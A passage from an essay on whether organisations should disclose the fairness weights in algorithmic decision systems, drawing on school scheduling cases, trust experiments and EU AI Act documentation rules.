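That seems too hopeful, because some critics knew about the equity analysis and rejected it. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, which the local branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP also signed, objected that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would start before 8 or after 9. It added that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so an equal distribution of changes would burden them more.

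The two sets of figures are compatible, because the district's 54% covered students of all ages. If half of each group were in elementary school and a third of those children had the desirable slot, about three quarters of the older students would need it for the average to reach 54%. The district could have published its weight on equity without revealing the fact that mattered most to these critics. If it had published its definition of equity and the results by age early enough, the critics could have challenged the measure before the vote.

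Vagueness had also protected the old schedule. Almost everyone could support later high school starts while nobody knew who would be worse off. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) noted that few parents had realised that later starts for teenagers would mean earlier ones for younger children, and that the algorithm "fueled the conflict". The existing times favoured white students, but nobody had been made to defend them. Withdrawing the plan ended the conflict but left that inequality in place.

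Two of the MIT researchers later helped San Francisco change the start times of all 133 of its public schools. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them now works, the researchers aimed for schedules that were "good enough" and gave officials a spreadsheet for selecting constraints and comparing thousands of options. The officials did not have to state weights in advance, and their objectives were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". The new times took effect in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff surveyed approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a summary of families' answers, gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, but 2.98 among African American families.

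San Francisco is encouraging evidence that people can agree on a choice without agreeing on weights. It is weaker evidence about public disclosure, since officials explored the options. California law also required later start times, and schools were teaching online when the district decided, so families had less of a routine to disrupt.

### Mistaken ideas of how experts work

The philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can make people trust experts less even when the experts deserve their trust. The argument runs roughly like this:

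1. Non-experts often have to rely on experts whose work they cannot check.
2. Many non-experts have a mistaken picture of how good experts work, for example that they never let values affect a judgement.
3. If experts openly describe what they do, these people will see that it does not match the picture.
4. They will then distrust experts who have done nothing wrong.

One of John's examples is the emails that hackers took from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. Ordinary discussion among scientists looked like evidence of fraud to readers who had an idealized view of how science works.

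Publishing fairness weights could easily lead people to trust a careful firm less than a less careful rival. Someone who thinks an unbiased model just "follows the data" may take a published weight of 0.6 on equal opportunity as proof of tampering. A rival that minimises the average error, and so gives the largest group the most influence, would have no such weight to disclose.

But John's argument is for protecting trust in expertise, and a fairness weight is a value judgement. Engineers may reasonably ask people to trust their measurement of a gap, but trusting the weight means accepting someone else's values without knowing what they are. Secrecy is also a fragile way to keep trust. The emails became public even though the researchers had never meant to publish them.

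John's second premise is still a reason to explain weights and not merely post them. An employer could show what happens without any fairness objective, so that readers do not assume that a model without one would be neutral. Researchers would need to test whether such an explanation raises or lowers trust. The distrust is also sometimes reasonable. Coyle observes that a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, whereas in policing and welfare many people doubt that the authorities are acting in their interests. She advises making the institutions trustworthy first in those settings.

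### Gaming and trade secrets

People who know how a model works may change their behaviour to get a better result. Whether this is a reason for secrecy depends on what they know. Suppose a lender's model uses the balance in an applicant's account on the day of the application. An applicant who learns this can borrow money from a relative for a day and raise their score without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant who learns the lender's fairness weight can't use it to raise their score, because the weight changes only the approval threshold.

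An exception arises when the threshold depends on self-reported group membership. With the lender's weight at 0.1, the threshold was 0.87 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so a group A applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would gain by claiming to be in group B. The lender could check membership where that is possible and acceptable. Otherwise, it has some reason to disclose the exact thresholds only to a regulator, though it could still tell applicants that a fairness objective affects them.

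Publishing a model's outcomes can help cheats more than publishing its weights. Suppose a false benefit claim brings €1,000 if it succeeds and costs €4,000 if the city detects it. Someone who cares only about money will cheat if the chance of detection is below 20%. If the city published a true positive rate of 15%, they would expect to profit from cheating. The city could publish only the gap in true positive rates between groups and give the rates themselves to an auditor, but then the public could not judge whether the model was useful.

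Amsterdam's public register described Smart Check's data but not its fairness measure, which is nearly the opposite of what a concern about gaming would suggest.

The argument for trade secrecy is that a company that spends years collecting data and designing a model might lose its advantage if it had to publish the details, and other companies would then have less reason to invest. This is a fair argument for protecting the model's parameters and perhaps its inputs. It is much weaker for two or three fairness weights, which would not let a competitor rebuild the model. A company that has found a better way to treat people fairly also has no obvious moral complaint if others copy its priorities.

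The results of rejected models are harder to release, because they could show a competitor which methods work and how well. Detailed results can also threaten privacy. For example, if a report shows that a model flagged all three applicants of some nationality, anyone who knows one of them learns something private about that person. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) covers conflicts between the technical measures that people use for privacy, fairness and transparency.

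Both problems limit who should see these details. A regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the full results, and the public could see the objectives, the weights and a summary of the alternatives. The fear of being sued over a stated race- or sex-based weight is a separate problem, and whether it is justified depends on the law.

### Knowledge without power

Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto the people least able to use the information. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency often assumes people can find information, understand it and act on it. An applicant who learns that a landlord's screening model gives equal opportunity a weight of 0.6 may have no other flat to apply for, and the landlord can now say that the criteria were public.

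Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits include a "power test", in which auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The question of control covers contracts, such as whether a public body can inspect a supplier's model or drop it without losing essential data. The question of benefits and errors covers burdens that a table of error rates leaves out. A welfare office may save money with a model that makes applicants wait longer and gather more documents, and Ragnedda and Ruiu would count those burdens as part of the model's performance. On contesting decisions, they want people to be able to reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy, and affected communities to have a say in the objectives before an organisation uses the system.

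They also warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, and an audit then presents it to the public as officially approved. A weight printed to two decimal places could easily serve this purpose.

None of this is a reason to keep weights secret, since people with a right of appeal need to know what they are appealing against. Amsterdam's Participation Council had seen the city's plans but could not stop them, while Boston's protesters stopped a plan whose goals they only partly knew. The protesters' success also shows that public disclosure may mainly help people who already have time and influence. As a remedy, Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents debates a policy over several days.

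### False and empty weights

An organisation can state a weight it never used. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named the practice of making an unfair model look fair. They showed that a company could train a simple model to imitate a complex one's decisions while displaying smaller gaps between groups, then present the simple model as an explanation of the complex one.

A simple rule can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. A simple rule copies 180 of these 200 decisions but refuses ten people the model approved in group A and approves ten it refused in group B, so it approves 50 from each group. The lender could truthfully say that the rule matches its model 90% of the time, even though the rule shows no gap in approval rates and the model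 has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Weights are even easier to fake. An employer that picked model B because it was cheapest to run could later announce a weight of 0.6, and no one could tell from B that the weight was made up. Nyrup's (2022) distinction between prospective and retrospective transparency about values, in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, is useful here. If the employer has to deposit its weights and selection rule with a regulator before training, it cannot fit them to a favourite model afterwards. If it has good reasons to revise them after seeing the results, as the university and its diversity committee did in the role play with law school data, it can deposit both versions and explain the change.

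A retraining audit tests the claim directly. The organisation gives an auditor its data, code, weights and random starting values, and the auditor retrains the model to see whether the result matches the one in use. A good match shows that the declared inputs can produce the model, but many other weights may lead to the same choice. The match also doesn't show whether the organisation trained and hid many other models, or whether its data are accurate.

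Retraining a model with the declared weights rarely reproduces the deployed model exactly, because differences in hardware and chance can change the result, so an auditor has to allow some tolerance. Suppose repeated training with the declared weights gives gaps between 0.08 and 0.13, and training with different weights gives gaps between 0.09 and 0.14. A deployed model with a gap of 0.10 could have been trained with either set of weights. Honest organisations can also fail to reproduce their own results, as Amsterdam did with some of its earlier work.

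Cryptography lets an organisation prove some claims about its model without disclosing the model. The organisation first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it. If anyone later changes a parameter, the model no longer matches the commitment. The organisation can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a calculation on hidden numbers gave a stated result without learning anything else about the numbers. The organisation could prove, for instance, that the committed model has a true-positive-rate gap below 0.05 on a particular dataset, or that a rejected applicant's score came from that model.

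In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using these tools to show that an organisation applies the same announced procedure to everyone. That would address Loi and colleagues' worry about the head physician's son, at least if the hospital makes every decision through the model. It would also weaken the trade secrecy argument, because a company could prove a fairness result while keeping its parameters private.

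But a proof verifies only the calculation. If the lender chooses the test data, it can pick 1,000 past applicants on whom its model does well, so somebody else should supply the data. If the labels are wrong, as they may have been in Amsterdam's records of "investigation-worthy" cases, the proof will still confirm the gap calculated from those labels. A proof also can't show that 0.05 was an acceptable limit or that true positive rates were the right thing to compare.

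A weight can also be genuine and still tell people little about the values at stake. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) disputes the common view that a formal trade-off between accuracy and fairness corresponds directly to a conflict between social values. A welfare office could reduce the harm of a wrongful flag by continuing to pay people while it investigates them. The people wrongly flagged would be much better off, even though the model, its error rates and its weights would stay the same. Publishing only the weights would give readers no reason to think of this option.

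### When withholding is justified

Only one of these objections rules out disclosing a weight entirely, which is that there may be no weight to disclose. If people chose a model without agreeing on a weight, the organisation can publish only the options they had and the one they chose. Concerns about gaming, trade secrecy and privacy can justify withholding inputs, exact thresholds and detailed results from the public, but not from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

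The worries about outrage and broken compromises are mostly about timing. A committee may need to deliberate in private, but it should publish its priorities and their effects while people can still change the plan. Boston's families could change theirs only by stopping it. Organisations should respond to mistaken ideas about expertise with a better explanation, to a lack of power with a right of appeal, and to the risk of false claims with independent tests on data the organisation did not choose.

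## How people respond when fairness priorities are explained

Stephen John warns that openness can reduce people's trust in experts who deserve it. His warning is partly a prediction, and researchers have tested versions of it. Disclosure can also have other effects, which studies often merge with trust. A rejected job applicant who reads the employer's fairness priorities might understand the choice of model better, trust the employer more or less, accept the rejection more readily, or find grounds for an appeal. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, an applicant who learns that the employer chose its model carelessly understands the choice better and has stronger grounds for an appeal, but trusts the employer less.

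### What users of recommender systems want to know

Sonboli and colleagues argue that users need to know a system's specific fairness objectives, mainly because people disagree about what fairness means. The researchers interviewed 30 students at an American university, half of them in computing or related subjects, to find out what an explanation should contain. The study had no comparison group and did not measure any effect.

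Much of each interview was about Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to ordinary finance. The students imagined a system that recommended borrowers to lenders and gave extra exposure to borrowers it would otherwise rarely show.

Very few participants had ever thought about whether a recommender system is fair to the people whose products or loans it lists. After a short discussion, many thought such fairness mattered, and most wanted the organisation to describe its fairness goals, either briefly or on a separate page. Many also wanted to know why borrowers in a particular region were short of funds and what good a loan there would do. Some resented the idea of being steered. One called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and asked for a short notice of the change and a list that singled nobody out.

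Sonboli and colleagues propose that an explanation should define the fairness objective, give the organisation's motive for adopting it, and avoid pushing users towards a decision, for example by letting them choose purely personal recommendations instead. An explanation can do all three without stating a numerical weight.

Letting users opt out can also hurt borrowers. Suppose a fairness objective would raise a neglected region's share of recommendations from 5% to 20%. If 60% of lenders switched it off, the region would get only 11%. The students were speaking from the position of the lenders, who would gain freedom from this option. In hiring, recruiters rather than applicants would control the equivalent switch.

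The same tension appears in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), another study of Kiva. Participants in the study often raised autonomy when they discussed fairness. One asked "how much do we want to play God" by telling lenders what is fair, when Kiva could instead give them filters to find the loans they consider most deserving.

Sonboli and colleagues warn that the students may have said what they thought an interviewer wanted to hear, especially about a charity. The interviews are useful evidence of what people ask about fairness objectives, but not of how they would behave after reading the answers.

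### Explaining an allocation and letting people change it

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven, divide snacks worth $1 to $5 each, which the participants kept. Each person assigned points to the snacks to show how much they wanted them. An algorithm from Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly, then allocated the snacks.

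Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7 at three stages. First they saw only the allocation. Next they read an explanation of the algorithm's rules and saw a table of everyone's points and items. Finally they could change the allocation, alone and then in a group discussion. The overall figures are subgroup averages weighted by subgroup size.

| Average fairness rating | Allocation only | After the explanation | After a chance to change it |
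|---|---|---|---|
| Own items, people who first thought them fair (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own items, people who first thought them less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own items, everyone (71) | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Whole group's result, everyone (71) | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation seems to have disappointed satisfied people and reassured dissatisfied ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if the explanation did nothing, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The averages for everyone, which avoid this problem, moved in opposite directions by a quarter of a point or less after the explanation, but rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points after people had a chance to change the result.

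Only five of the 23 groups changed the allocation, so better allocations cannot explain most of the rise. In interviews, participants said they had learned how hard it was to improve on the original by trying alternatives, and had learned why others wanted particular items through the discussion. But every group went through the stages in the same order and there was no comparison group, so the rise could come from control, conversation or more time with the problem.

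The explanation did help some people identify a disagreement about fairness. Each person's items were worth a certain number of points to them, and the algorithm tried to maximise the product of these totals. In a group of three, an allocation worth 600, 500 and 250 points has a larger product (75 million) than one worth 400 points to each person (64 million), so the algorithm would choose it. One participant wanted a smaller gap between people. He had read the rule without objecting, and disagreed only when he saw the uneven result. If other people react as he did, a published objective will provoke little debate until people also see its results.

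Participants also told interviewers that the rules alone did not make them trust the algorithm, although no survey measured the effect of the rules separately. Lee and colleagues contrast this with René Kizilcec's experiment on an algorithm that adjusted the grades students gave one another. Explaining the method raised trust, but showing the original grades and the adjustments as well lowered it among students who did not get the grade they expected.

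### Whether people can object

The table of points made it harder for some of Lee and colleagues' participants to object. Seven found it difficult to express dissatisfaction because they had done well according to their points, and 11 found it difficult to go against the totals. In one group, a person with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third member then pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The intended recipient became uncomfortable, and the group did not change the allocation.

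The table also led twelve participants to blame unsatisfactory results on how people had assigned their points rather than on the algorithm. That may be reasonable when people choose their own inputs, but job applicants have no such control. A published weight could still discourage them from objecting if it makes the employer's choice look like the result of a calculation.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) separately examined the effects of explanations and the ability to contest a decision. Explanations improved people's views of how fairly they had been informed, while the ability to contest improved their views of the procedure. Both views contributed to people's sense of overall fairness, with no interaction found between them. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

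An organisation should therefore not expect a better explanation to make up for the lack of an appeal process. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that explanations usually cover a particular outcome, although people may want to contest choices made while building the system. The weights given to fairness objectives are one of those choices. People can feel that a procedure is fair without being able to overturn a bad decision. To measure whether they can overturn one, researchers would have to give people a decision containing a mistake and count how many found it and got it corrected.

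### Trust in people who state their values

A scientist who states a value is like a model builder who publishes a fairness weight, because both acknowledge a value judgement. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of scientists' value statements in two online experiments, with 494 and 482 American adults. Participants read about a fictional scientist who studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may harm health.

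They then saw a slide from one of Spence's talks. Some versions said that economic growth should be a top national priority, some said that public health should be, and the rest mentioned no values. In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. In the second, Spence recommended either stricter or looser regulation. The table shows how ratings, on seven-point scales, differed from those for a slide that mentioned no values.

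| What Spence did | Stated priority | Trust | Personal qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed the evidence | Economic growth | −0.89 | −0.75 |
| Assessed the evidence | Public health | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| Recommended a policy | Economic growth | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| Recommended a policy | Public health | −0.27 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

The loss of trust may be smaller than the trust column suggests. One item on that scale measured whether people trusted Spence to draw conclusions independent of political values. People who have just read about Spence's priorities might give a lower rating on that item because they now know more. Ratings of personal qualities, such as honesty and competence, fell less.

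Stating a priority could lower trust in Spence even among participants who shared it. Among participants who put public health first, trust fell by 0.92 points when Spence stated the same priority and concluded that BPA was harmful. When Spence stated that priority but found no harm, trust fell by only 0.19, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People may discount a conclusion that suits the speaker's values. These subgroups had only about 150 people each, spread over three versions of the slide, so the estimates are rough.

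In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults and a standard scale of perceived trustworthiness. Spence scored 5.05 out of 7 without a stated value and 4.94 with one. After adjustment for Spence's conclusion, the difference was −0.12 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.28 to 0.04, p = 0.143). This result is compatible with a small penalty, but not with one as large as Elliott and colleagues found.

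The content of Spence's statement affected ratings more than whether Spence disclosed a value. Participants rated Spence almost a point lower for concluding that BPA was harmless, and about 0.6 points higher for valuing public health than for valuing economic growth. If that 0.6-point gap is split evenly around the 4.94 average, the scores are about 5.2 for public health and 4.6 for growth, and the score for disclosing no value falls between them. An average effect near zero can therefore combine a gain for a popular priority with a loss for an unpopular one. Whether participants shared the stated value made no detectable difference.

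Hicks and Lobato also reanalysed the 2017 data with their own method and still found a penalty, so method does not explain the disagreement. They suggest that the pandemic may have got people used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and BPA is much less divisive than climate change, so the penalty could be larger in other samples or on other topics.

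In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), American adults read a medical scientist's personal account of the values behind the scientist's work on an AI technology, and such accounts increased trust. But a fairness weight is harder to like than an account of good motives, because it also reveals what the builder was willing to give up.

### When trust should fall

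Higher trust is a good result only if the model or its builder deserves it. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants trust a careful employer and 70 of 100 trust a careless one. After both employers publish their priorities and results, 85 applicants trust the careful employer and 35 trust the careless one. Average trust has fallen from 70% to 60%, but correct judgements have risen from 100 to 150 out of 200. Researchers who reported only the average would conclude that disclosure had failed.

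The experiments with Dr. Spence could not distinguish a deserved loss of trust from an undeserved one, because participants could not check whether the stated values had distorted the science. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing people a sound model and a flawed one, each with and without disclosure, and testing whether disclosure widens the gap in trust between the models.

In Lee and colleagues' interviews, explanations corrected both unfounded suspicions and overly favorable assumptions. One woman had received so many items that she wondered whether the other participant had given them to her because of her sex. The table showed that he had wanted only certain items, which removed her suspicion. Other people got their first choice and assumed everyone else had too, and they lowered their ratings when they saw that this was wrong. Parents in Amsterdam would similarly have had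 good reason to trust Smart Check less if the city had published the tool's false positive rate for parents.

### Openness and the acceptance of public decisions

People can also become more accepting without good reason. Jenny de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* (2014) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who thought a decision process was open considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of openness depended more on cues, such as statements from outside sources, than on how open the process really was. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. An organisation might therefore win more acceptance from a respected outsider's praise of its openness than from publishing how it weighs fairness objectives.

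Giving people the reasons for a decision seems to matter more than showing them the debate behind it. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) gave people descriptions of decisions at a school and varied the information about how representatives had reached them. When representatives decided behind closed doors, giving careful reasons afterwards made people more willing to accept the procedure. Showing people the whole process increased acceptance further only when the representatives argued respectfully and rationally.

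That supports letting a committee debate its weights in private, but if it explains its reasons only after deciding, people who want to change the plan will hear them too late.

People's responses also depend on what the decision is about. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argued that openness works less well when a decision trades money against human life or well-being. In the experiment, as described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), 1,032 people read about either closing a library to fund a non-profit or building pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. Some learned nothing about the process, others received reasons after the decision, and the rest read about a fully open process. When the process was fully open, people accepted the library decision even if they disagreed with it. In the road safety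 case, people were more willing to protest when the process was fully open than when they received reasons afterwards.

This fits Fiske and Tetlock's account of taboo trade-offs, but more protest is a bad result only if the aim is acceptance. If the council was wrong to save money on barriers, openness was useful because it encouraged people to object. *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, de Fine Licht's 2014 thesis of five experiments, found that giving people reasons made decisions seem legitimate as effectively as fuller openness did, or more so. This should encourage decision-makers, but it doesn't show the public whether the reasons are good.

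### From stated values to numerical weights

This evidence applies only partly to numerical weights. Dr. Spence's slide named a priority but did not show how much Spence would sacrifice for it. Lee and colleagues explained a rule with a fixed formula, so nobody learned that a different weight would have produced a different allocation.

The experiment on policy recommendations is probably the best guide to trust, because choosing a weight is more like recommending a policy than reporting a fact. Spence lost little trust by stating a concern for public health, but a full point by stating a concern for economic growth. By analogy, an employer might lose little trust by disclosing its weight on equal opportunity and much more by disclosing its weight on cost. The analogy is loose, since Spence had no power over the participants, whereas an employer's weight can decide whether a reader gets a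 job.

Findings about understanding will probably carry over least to fairness weights. Most people can understand that a scientist cares about public health, but a weight of 0.4 on the selection-rate gap is harder to interpret because its effect depends on how the gaps are scaled. Readers may also take small differences too seriously. Lee and colleagues suspected that exact numbers had drawn attention to trivial gaps, such as 50 points out of 1,000, and suggested less precise displays, such as circles of different sizes. An employer could show which model it would choose across a range of fairness weights, so that readers can see whether moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the choice.

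Researchers could test the effects of disclosure directly by randomly assigning rejected job applicants to receive no disclosure, the objectives in words, the weights, or the weights and the results of the models the employer didn't choose. They could then ask applicants which model the employer would have chosen with a different weight, whether they trust the employer, and whether they accept the rejection. They could also plant an error in some of the decisions and record who appeals successfully.

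## What current law makes organisations disclose

Neither European Union law nor American federal law requires organisations in general to publish their fairness weights. Some rules come close by requiring a record of what a model optimises or an explanation of its decisions. Others cover only outcomes, and American discrimination law gives some organisations a reason not to write their weights down. The main disclosure rules in December 2026 were as follows.

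| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Who sees it | Does it reach weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical file | What the system optimises for, trade-offs, test results | Authorities and some outside assessors | Probably, if the builder used any | Applies to hiring, credit and welfare systems from 2 December 2027 |
| Draft standard prEN 18283 | A fairness measure for each risk, with tolerances | Authorities | Only indirectly | Draft |
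| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Rarely | Covers the same high-risk systems |
| EU data protection law | How the organisation used the person's data to reach a result | The person affected | Sometimes | In force |
| New York City hiring law | Selection rates and ratios by sex and race | The public | No | In force |
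| Colorado AI law | Notice, and an explanation of an adverse decision | The person affected | No | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal purchasing guidance | Documents about a language model | The agency buying it | Possibly | In force |

### The AI Act's technical file

The AI Act classifies many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Most of the duties for these systems fall on the provider, which develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. An employer that builds its own hiring tool is both. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to help companies follow them were late.

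Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers to examine their data for possible biases, and to detect, prevent and mitigate those likely to harm people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It does not name a fairness measure. Davis and Schwemer studied how four EU laws, including the AI Act, use the word "fairness", and they describe its legal meaning as unclear in their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

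The provider must also keep a technical file. The contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* are the closest EU law comes to requiring a record of the weights given to competing objectives. The file must state what the system is designed to optimise and how much its various parameters matter. It must also give the main design choices and the reasons for them, the metrics used to test for discriminatory impacts, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible.

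A builder who trained a model with the eight-measure loss of Rahman and colleagues could hardly state what the model optimises for without giving the eight weights and λ. The duty is less clear for an employer that trained three ordinary models for accuracy and then used a weight to choose among them. Each model was designed to optimise accuracy, and the employer could argue that the weight was part of a later business decision. But the file must also record decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions a provider adopts to meet the Act's requirements. Choosing a less accurate model to reduce bias looks like such a trade-off. Choosing between two fairness gaps probably does too, although the list does not mention conflicts between fairness measures.

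*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, will let small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, give less detail by completing a simplified form that the European Commission has to write. Many firms that sell hiring software are small enough to use this form, so its questions could affect disclosure more than the wording of the full list.

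The amendment also let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems may do so if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and deployers and the makers of other systems now have a similar permission. They may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants but make later checks harder. An outside auditor trying to retrain a model with its declared weights might find that the ethnicity data no longer existed. Amsterdam's arrangement, in which officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, would fit the conditions better, provided the city still had the data.

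### The bias profile

A draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, fills in much of what Article 10 leaves open. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements. Most companies will therefore probably use it. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard supporting the Act, on quality management. prEN 18283 opened for public comment that month, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, lists a draft dated November.

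According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise all fairness measures at once. It sets out roughly this procedure:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU Charter's ban on discrimination.
2. Choose a fairness measure for each risk and justify it.
3. Fix the tolerance for each measure before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output, on the basis that the provider has to show the system is acceptable.
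5. Record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical file.

Setting the tolerance first makes it harder for a provider to choose one that suits its results, although the provider could still run informal trials beforehand and set a tolerance it expects to meet.

A tolerance also does not show how the provider chose among the models that meet it. Suppose the employer with three hiring models allows a selection-rate gap of up to 0.15 and a true-positive-rate gap of up to 0.10. Model A fails because its selection-rate gap is 0.20. Model B, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, and model C, with gaps of 0.13 and 0.07, both pass. The bias profile would contain the justification for both measures and both limits, but an inspector still could not tell why the employer picked B. The file would also need to include a weight, a selection rule or a plain reason, which the Annex IV duty to record trade-offs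 might require.

The draft gives providers wide discretion. Its official scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, covers bias caused by data and by "algorithm design choices", which is broader than Article 10's focus on data. But the scope describes bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so it may not cover a disparity that an applicant objects to but neither company specified as unwanted. The draft only recommends testing for real-world outcomes, Napolitano notes, so a provider could comply without finding out what happened to the people its tool rejected.

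Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, question whether standards bodies should make these decisions. In their view, the AI Act leaves difficult moral questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. These organisations arguably lack the authority to settle the questions themselves, but if they wait for all the interested parties to agree, they may never reach a decision. The draft avoids part of this dilemma by leaving the choice of measure to each provider, which makes it more important for somebody outside the company to see that choice.

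Even how the standards are written is hard to follow from outside. Mittelstadt (2024) observed in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* that manufacturers play the central role and civil society groups usually have a secondary one, partly because they lack money. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

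### Who can open the file

The technical file is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some products. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare will assess themselves, so often nobody outside the company will read the file unless an authority asks for it.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get it. These include the equality bodies that investigate discrimination complaints in most European countries. Under the amended *Article 77*, such bodies can request any documentation they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If the documents are not enough, an equality body can ask the regulator to organise tests of the system. Mittelstadt considers these two rights the main tools equality bodies will have for detecting discrimination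 by AI. But *Article 77 powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* requires the bodies to treat what they receive as confidential, so they cannot simply publish a company's fairness priorities.

They also need a reason to look. The campaign group Global Witness investigated how Facebook delivered job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, women were 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that the delivery was discriminatory, and Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling. Meta argued that its system is meant to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. The statement of what a system optimises for would record an aim like that, but the case began because outsiders counted the results.

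Public bodies, lenders and certain insurers that deploy a high-risk system will also have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and notify the regulator of the result. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for this purpose. A related Commission method for EU-funded researchers uses no weights. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. This stops a small benefit to one right from cancelling out a severe harm to another in the assessment. Someone who approves a system with a moderate risk to privacy and a high risk of discrimination has therefore made a trade-off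 with no number to disclose, and should have to explain it in words.

### Explanations for the person affected

The AI Act offers rejected applicants a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but they have no right to the bias profile. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

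The European consumer organisation BEUC successfully campaigned for this right. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, a fairness objective that changed the result would be one of the main elements of the decision. An employer might reply that the main elements are the applicant's qualifications. No court has ruled on this, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

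The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a similar right. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to a commentary on the AlgoSoc website, the AI Act's new right can still be useful even if the GDPR already requires an explanation. One difference is that the AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include those a human makes with the system's help.

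The EU's Court of Justice has read the GDPR right broadly. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

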